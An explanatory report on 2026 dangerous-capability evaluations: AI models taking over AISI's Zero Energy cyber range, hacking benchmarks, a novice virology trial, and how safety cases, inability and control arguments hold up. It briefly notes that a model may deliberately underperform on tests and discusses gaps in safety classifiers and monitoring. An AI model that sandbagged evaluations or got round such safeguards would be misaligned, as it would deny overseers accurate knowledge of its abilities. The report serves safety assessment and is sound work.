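AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. Both Astra models reached the goal, administrative control of the company's research systems, in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the times and costs:

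| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared those five hours with the five months that AISI had spent, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the test. Nobody had timed human attackers on the range.

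GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, which shows that it was reliable at this task, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would still do this about one time in twenty. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret. The goal was all-or-nothing, so a modest difference in ability could separate a model that always fails from one that always succeeds. AISI also notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

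AISI's staff were surprised. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Staff were also struck that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, to measure what the models could do. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with the released models. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, watching for intruders and responding. AISI had planned in April to build ranges with real-time responses to attacks, but Zero Energy did not yet have them.

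Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits from AISI's technical report. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Its size could help or hinder an attacker, because a larger network has more ways in but is harder to navigate.

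The most important flaw was a network configuration mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. In effect, they began as attackers who already had a foothold. AISI's earlier ranges gave models a foothold on purpose, so the mistake does not make Zero Energy easier than those ranges. But the test no longer showed whether a model could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

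Like other test results, these could also understate what the models can do. AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Which explanations the design rules out

The models could not have passed Zero Energy by using leaked answers. AISI had not planted a solution and had never used the range before, and the models had no internet access during the test. They could have learned general hacking methods from their training data, as human specialists learn them from books, but there was no existing account of how to get through this network.

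GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, with the same mistake in it, so a change in how AISI ran the test doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded. The mistake may still have helped them pass, since they might have failed if they had started with only the intended access.

The test's design cannot rule out that OpenAI trained the Astra models on other simulated networks, which would help them on this one. But such practice matters less here than for the ARC-AGI puzzles, which interest researchers mainly as a sign of wider reasoning ability. The ability to break into a well-secured network that a model has never seen is dangerous, even if it came from practice on simulated ones.

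Leaks and familiarity remain a serious problem on tests built from known flaws. ExploitBench gives a model a publicly known flaw in browser software and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but only 39% on a version of the test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have read about the older flaws in its training data, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the 100% score exaggerates how well the model would do against a newly discovered flaw.

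### FrontierCyber and its Elite tier

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, provides another check with a benchmark of 226 challenges on real, current software and devices. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the systems keep the defences they would have in practice. The company plants no weaknesses and does not tell the model where to look.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same version of the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

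| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

As of September 2026, even GPT-6 Astra had failed every Elite challenge. It is hard to judge how far beyond the model's ability those challenges were, because Irregular's predictions of difficulty evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite tier may therefore contain some challenges that a slightly better model could solve.

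GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, which Irregular is reporting to the companies. The model cannot have memorised these flaws, because nobody had described them. Some test conditions were still easier than real life. For example, Irregular had disabled one of a browser's main protections. With it on, an attacker would need a second flaw to take over the whole browser.

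Some skills improved more than others. On a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On short tests of evasion, the ability to get past defences unnoticed, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The model had become much better at finding ways into systems but not noticeably better at evasion. Zero Energy had no active defenders, so the model might not have kept its perfect record there if a team of people had been looking for intruders.

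Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". However, AISI thinks its results on Zero Energy support OpenAI's highest risk rating for cyberattacks, which OpenAI defines partly by novel attacks on hardened targets. Both can be right if "hardened" covers a range of defences. Zero Energy was better protected than AISI's earlier networks, but it had a configuration mistake, a missing protection and nobody defending it. These results suggest that GPT-6 Astra could defeat some strong defences but not the strongest that Irregular tried.

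### How quickly the ability spread

Mythos Preview and the Astra models are closed models, which people can use only through services that the developer controls. The developer can monitor use, block dangerous requests or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. When a closed model is the first to pass a test of a dangerous ability, defenders have a chance to prepare before an open-weight model passes it.

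For most of 2025, open-weight models reached the hacking ability of the best closed models 6 to 10 months later. By mid-2026 the delay was 4 to 7 months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The best open-weight model AISI tested for this estimate, GLM-5.2, had not completed The Last Ones. AISI cautioned that it could not use the estimate to predict whether open-weight models would soon match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

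The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. CAISI (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts.

| Model on The Last Ones | Weights | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts completed |
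|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models as of July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The open-weight models were about three months behind when measured by first completion. Kimi K3 was level with Opus 4.6 on average steps, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 five months earlier. The five-month estimate is probably more reliable because it uses all ten attempts, while the three-month estimate depends on a single success. If Opus 4.6 also had a one-in-ten chance of completing the attack, it would still have failed all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

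Kimi K3 was also well behind the best closed models, which had continued to improve. On ExploitBench, it did not gain full control of the targeted program, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks in the agencies' tests.

CAISI observed that the ability to complete The Last Ones was no longer limited to a small set of models, since four closed models had also done it. Lower prices could spread the ability further. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. AISI had not tried to optimise its set-up for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. By December, AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on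 Zero Energy, so it could not yet say how far behind other companies' models were.

### Written virology tests and real laboratory work

A test of a model's biology advice measures danger less directly than a test on a cyber range, because a model that only gives advice needs a person to do the physical work. On a cyber range, the model carries out the attack itself, and a real attack would also take place on computers.

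By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of how to plan and correct experiments. One of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions that experts wrote in technical language. The results raised concern that models could help untrained people produce dangerous viruses.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that ability carried over to the laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks imitated the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google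 and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 could not use language models. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

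The models seem to have helped with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

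The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit, because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without models and 40% with them. A separate group of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With the success rates that actually occurred, the trial's chances of detecting a benefit were much lower:

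| If models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to | Chance that the trial would have detected it |
|---|---|
| about 12% | 36% |
| about 17% | 73% |

A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore consistent with models nearly doubling the success rate. The trial shows more clearly how many beginners succeed with a model's help. Four of 77 did, so the true rate for similar beginners using these models in these conditions is unlikely to exceed about 13%. The models of mid-2025 scored high on written tests, but they did not enable most beginners to do this work.

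Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The written tests may leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard, such as manual skill and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. The participants may also not have known how to use the models well, since beginners often can't ask a precise question or notice a wrong answer as an expert can. Two in five of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so using them more would probably not have been enough.

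The models also gave some wrong advice, and in the DNA task they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. This is a weakness in the models themselves, and later versions may not share it. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make fewer such mistakes.

The trial therefore doesn't show how much later models would help, especially with specialised tools or more practised users. Nor does it show what they would add for a trained biologist, who would already have many of the practical skills the beginners lacked. But the work was easier than it would be for someone acting alone, because Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project.

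## What does a failed safety evaluation show, and for how long?

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, testers learn that one version of the model, in one set-up, did not complete certain tasks in a certain number of attempts. To conclude that the model is safe, a developer has to make further claims, for example that the tests cover every practical route to the harm and that nobody will later find a better way to use the model. These claims are easy to defend when the model is far from dangerous. They became much harder to defend in 2026, when leading models passed some of the tests and improved quickly between tests.

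### Safety cases

A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents in industries such as energy and transport between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies there had mostly followed design rules, and critics objected that following rules did not make them examine whether their systems were safe. Reviewers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

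The developer has to state the aim of the case and its limits. In a sketch for an AI model, Buhl and colleagues set the aim of keeping the model's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The sketch also specifies who may use the model, what safeguards are in place and how much the model may improve before the developer has to write a new case.

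*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI model is safe, using the example of a robber who will not steal a diamond. An inability argument holds that the model could not cause the harm even if someone removed every restriction on it, just as a baby who can't walk yet could not steal the diamond. A control argument relies on safeguards such as monitoring, which are like the walls of a jail that holds the robber. A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause the harm but won't, like a robber who could steal the diamond but won't. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the word of an AI adviser that has proved at least as credible as human experts.

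### The claims behind an inability argument

To make an inability argument, a developer first asks a red team, a group that plays the attackers, to list ways in which people or the model itself could cause the harm. Trying these out would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, safer tasks that the model should be able to do if it could cause the harm. For example, Clymer and colleagues consider a model that earns money online and copies itself to other computers. Their proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. If the model can't do that, it presumably can't do the rest.

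The argument works only if all of these claims are true:

| Claim | An example of how it could be false |
|---|---|
| The red team has found the practical routes to harm | Attackers think of a route that the team missed |
| The proxy tasks are no harder than the harm itself | The model can cause the harm without the skill that the tasks measure |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after training on them | The grading software rejects correct solutions |
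| The testers have brought out the model's full ability | A better harness or a larger token budget would have let it succeed |
| The model will stay incapable for as long as people use it | The developer updates it, or somebody builds a better tool for it |

An argument can be weak even when each of its claims is well supported. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, it should be only 59% sure that all five are true. To be 95% sure of all five, it would need to be about 99% sure of each. If any claim is false, the model may still be harmless, but its failures on the tests no longer show that.

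Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety case template for frontier AI* how a developer could turn the argument into specific tests for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide attacks into conventional ones, which experts can list, and novel ones, which they can't. Each conventional risk combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker has technical skills but no security expertise, and uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model does not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

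The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. Testers can interpret the scores only if they know how people perform without the model. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 5% of the challenges and apprentices solve 20%. The result supports the developer's claim if non-experts using the model solve 12%, but refutes it if they solve 25%.

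Testers then have to choose whether the model works alone, gets hints from an expert, or serves as people's assistant. One kind of test cannot replace the others, because a model that gives a non-expert little help in a chat could do much more when someone who can program connects it to hacking software. Goemans and colleagues also ask testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain, and to let independent reviewers read the records.

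No test can cover an attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the template therefore relies on monitoring the model after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues write that this could fail because the harm may happen before anyone can respond, or because a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

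### Where the claims break down

The template saves work by concentrating on the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that the same tasks are easy for models and people. On Irregular's hacking benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the challenges labelled hard than of those labelled medium. A model could therefore fail the simplest attack on a red team's list and still succeed at one the team thought was beyond it.

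Proxy tasks can also be harder than causing the harm they stand in for. For example, testing whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack alone is too demanding if the worry is that it will help a criminal with the one step the criminal can't do. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks that the model does poorly on, and suggest that outsiders check the selection.

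Weak test set-ups are the best-documented problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI stopped the harness from deleting the model's reasoning. A developer that used a similar harness for a hacking test might report a misleadingly low score in good faith.

Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning, or extra training on the proxy tasks, to check for hidden ability. If a model still fails after training on human demonstrations of a task, they consider that strong evidence that it can't do the task. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, is weaker evidence, because a model that never finds a successful approach gets no reward to learn from.

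Training on demonstrations can also fail to reveal an ability. The examples may be too few or too similar, or the model may be able to do the task only by a method the demonstrators didn't use. A hostile state might have better training material than the testers, such as a private collection of software flaws. A model may also underperform on purpose during a test.

A flawed task does more damage in a safety test than in an ordinary benchmark. OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working code. If a developer treats a model as dangerous once it completes eight of ten tasks, and three of the ten have this fault, no model can reach the threshold. Developers are also less likely to look for such faults in a safety test, because failure is the result they expect and want.

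A sound result can quickly become outdated. In AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer version completed the industrial range that an earlier one had failed a month before. New software can also make a result outdated, even if the model doesn't change. Clymer and colleagues note that a red team will probably not find the best software for a given task, so the developer has to argue that later tools won't add enough to make the model dangerous.

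### What zero successes can establish

Suppose a model fails a task in all of n independent attempts. The highest success rate p that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
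| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a model fails all n attempts at a task, and n is more than about 30, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is approximately 3 divided by n. Ten failures are weak evidence that a model can't do the task, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one of every 18 tests.

A hundred failures rule out much more, but they are still consistent with a 3% success rate, which can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail all 100 attempts in about one test in 20. An attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on one of its ranges with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 100 attempts would cost $8,500.

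How much this matters depends on the kind of attack. An attacker breaking into a guarded network may get only a few tries before the defenders notice, but one searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail thousands of times without anyone knowing.

No realistic number of test attempts could prove the risk level in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. To show that a model succeeds less than once in ten million attempts, testers would need about 30 million failures in a row. That success rate is also different from the probability of a catastrophe, which requires somebody to make the attempt and other defences to fail. A developer can't get from test results to such a low probability without assumptions about all of those steps. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits because they think a number would make the estimate look more rigorous than anyone can currently make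 it.

The calculation also assumes that a model with the ability could succeed on any attempt. Suppose that before testing, a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and there is a 10% chance that a fault in the harness makes success impossible. After a long run of failures, testers can dismiss the possibility that the model has the ability and the harness works. The remaining possibilities are that the model has the ability but the harness is broken, which had a 5% chance before testing, and that the model lacks the ability, which had a 50% chance. The chance that the model has the ability is now 5/55, or about 9%, and more attempts in the same harness cannot lower it.

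The circuit-building model that ran out of tokens is a real example. It passed 1 of 48 attempts, which by the same kind of calculation puts its success rate almost certainly below 10%. With twice the token limit, it succeeded just over half the time. The 10% ceiling was correct for the original set-up but greatly understated what the model could do.

Whether a model fails a test 10 times or 100, its failures don't show that the next model will fail. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. More attempts with Sol would have given AISI a more precise estimate of Sol's success rate, but would not have shown that Astra would succeed.

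### Safety margins

A developer can strengthen an inability argument by showing that a model is far from being dangerous. Clymer and colleagues call this distance a margin of safety and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the harmful task, or with parts of it. Their example is GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3. New software might make GPT-2 somewhat more useful to an attacker, but would be very unlikely to make it capable of causing a catastrophe.

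All-or-nothing tests are poor at measuring how close a model is to passing, because a model that nearly finishes a long task and one that fails early can both score zero. To tell them apart, testers need to record how many steps each model completed, or give each one a series of tasks of increasing length.

If testers know how fast models are improving, they can estimate how long a margin will last. Suppose a harmful attack would take an expert 40 hours, and the best model can reliably complete tasks that take an expert 5 hours. The length of task the model can complete has to double three times to reach 40 hours. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and at that rate the margin would last two years. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, which would shorten the margin to 14 months. Two new models then exceeded that trend as well.

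A margin therefore has to be wide enough to allow for errors in the forecast, and wider than the largest improvement a model is likely to make before the next test. On ARC-AGI-3, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in the same harness added 55 points, so a developer who had considered a gap of 30 or 40 points comfortable would have been wrong within one release.

The drawback of a wide margin is that developers must treat some models as dangerous before they are. They may delay a useful product, pay for safeguards they don't yet need, or refuse legitimate requests from people such as security researchers. Companies that use narrower margins can release sooner, which puts pressure on the more cautious ones.

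### Early-warning tests

An early-warning test is easier than causing the harm it warns about, so a model should pass the test before it becomes dangerous. The developer then has time to prepare safeguards or harder tests. But the test is most useful before models pass it. Afterward, it cannot show how close they are to being able to cause the harm.

Models had mastered the virology questions by 2025, but the laboratory trial with beginners suggested that developers couldn't tell from the written test how wide a safety margin remained.

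Tests of whether AI can automate AI research have reached the same stage. The worry is that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that safety work can't keep up. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no previously tested public model had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. METR said that finding one by testing alone would require developing more hard tasks.

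METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR also relied on the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. Its judgement was reasonable, but it was no longer a simple inability argument, in which the developer concludes that a model can't do the harm because it fails the tests.

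By September, METR depended even more on the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had access to the model for ten working days and ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

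Other evidence from the same period is consistent with this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated and that the company kept its "low" risk rating with less confidence. In November, METR presented its results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

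### Retesting and expiry dates

Developers can retest a model at fixed intervals, after it improves by a set amount, or both. A fixed interval is simple to enforce, but a model may change a great deal between tests. Testing after a set amount of improvement avoids this problem, as long as the developer can measure the improvement.

Buhl and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their sketch of a safety case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and software, and for a limited amount of extra training, measured relative to pre-training compute. When either allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new case. The allowance for software is a forecast, so a sudden advance in harnesses could use it up in much less than a year.

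Rerunning a test can be inexpensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy cost roughly $2,000, at a median of $168 each, but building the range had taken five months. Most of the work of retesting is therefore making new tests when models pass the old ones, and this work grows as progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, a given margin lasts half as long, so testers have to test more often and replace their tests sooner.

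A safety case with an expiry date lapses unless the developer renews it. Clymer and colleagues compare this to the certificates that other industries have to renew, and recommend that auditors watch for new evidence and revoke approval at once if the argument fails. The drawback is that a business that depends on a model may lose it because a test is late, even if the model is no more dangerous than before.

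Letting a safety case expire also works only if someone can withdraw the model. A developer can switch off a closed model if it is willing to, but people can keep using an open-weight model after its safety case expires. Goemans and colleagues say a safety case for an open-weight model may therefore need more foresight. In practice, the developer has to argue that the model will remain harmless with every tool people are likely to build for it.

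Clymer and colleagues also apply safety cases to a model's use inside the company. If a developer tests a model only before public release, its staff may already have used the model for research without anyone examining any risks from that use.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, addresses the expiry problem with a threshold for progress that speeds up dramatically because of AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

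Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

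In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

METR published a separate study of Anthropic's research on the same day. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate as roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of two is in the middle of that range, so nobody could tell from measurement alone whether Anthropic had crossed it.

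Outsiders can't check the estimate properly either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence. Outside review can still change a developer's case. METR (2026) updated its review of the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

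Anthropic told investors in a filing at the start of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

Unlike a threshold that requires a failed or passed test, one that counts expectations lets the developer act before the dangerous model exists, without waiting for a test that might miss the ability. But it depends on the company's own forecast, and forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong in both directions. A company could also persuade itself for too long that the doubling was still some way off.

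Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so doubling it through methods alone requires them to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold speed-up in methods requires four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that about ten times as much labour is needed.

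She calls this figure very uncertain, and it depends on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. But if it is even roughly right, the usual test of inability has a weakness. In June, METR had good reason to think that Mythos 5 could not carry out a long research project alone. AI systems could nevertheless make the people at Anthropic several times as productive, which is enough to speed up development. A model could then fail a test of full automation and still be able to do what people were worried about.

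### Biology, step changes and OpenAI's reviews

Anthropic still argues that its models lack the ability to help with the most serious biological threats. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, so for those it has to rely on safeguards.

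Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar limitation in its section on misaligned models, that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

His doubt is well founded if the tests are meant to give warning about the next model. A developer that sees no sign of an ability in one model may find it fully formed in its successor, as AISI did on Zero Energy. The tests can still catch the ability in the successor if the developer runs them before anyone uses the model. But the developer loses time to prepare when an ability appears this suddenly, so the practical remedy is to have safeguards ready before test results show they are needed.

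OpenAI has begun to write its own safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes them as safety arguments based on evidence, and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The first review closes part of the gap left by testing only before public release. For cyberattacks, OpenAI gives both Astra models its highest risk rating, so it can no longer argue that they are safe because they lack the ability. Its case has to rest on safeguards and on how the models behave.

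### How much weight inability can still bear

Goemans and colleagues call inability the "simplest and best understood argument" that a system won't do something harmful. If a model can't do something harmful, it doesn't matter whether its goals are good, whether users get around its filters, or whether the company's monitoring works. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous abilities as practical and strong enough, with a large margin of safety, to reduce the risk to an acceptable level without other arguments.

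The same researchers rate these tests as weak for more powerful systems, because a model that could automate half of all mental work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list. They therefore expected developers to stop arguing that their models are unable to cause serious harm and argue instead that the models are under control, and later that they are trustworthy. Critics of relying on inability think the most advanced models already require this change. The Zero Energy results and METR's failure to find an upper limit for Mythos 5 are good evidence for their view.

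The critics are right about the leading models' hacking abilities, and largely right about AI research. Their case is less clear for novel biological weapons, because someone would still have to do physical work to turn a model's advice into harm, and outsiders don't know how wide Anthropic's margin is. For small or old models, failing a test by a wide margin is still about the best safety evidence available.

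Control arguments have the same problem, because they also rely on a claim of inability. The developer has to show that neither the model nor its users can get around the safeguards, and does this by having a red team try and fail. This evidence has every weakness of the original argument, including the chance that the red team missed a method. Safeguards can also have gaps that nobody is testing for. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous material, and revised its assessment of the risk from known weapons.

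Developers of open-weight models have to justify a release mainly by arguing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, because users can strip out its safeguards and train away its good behaviour. These releases need the widest safety margin, since the developer cannot withdraw the model if that argument later fails.
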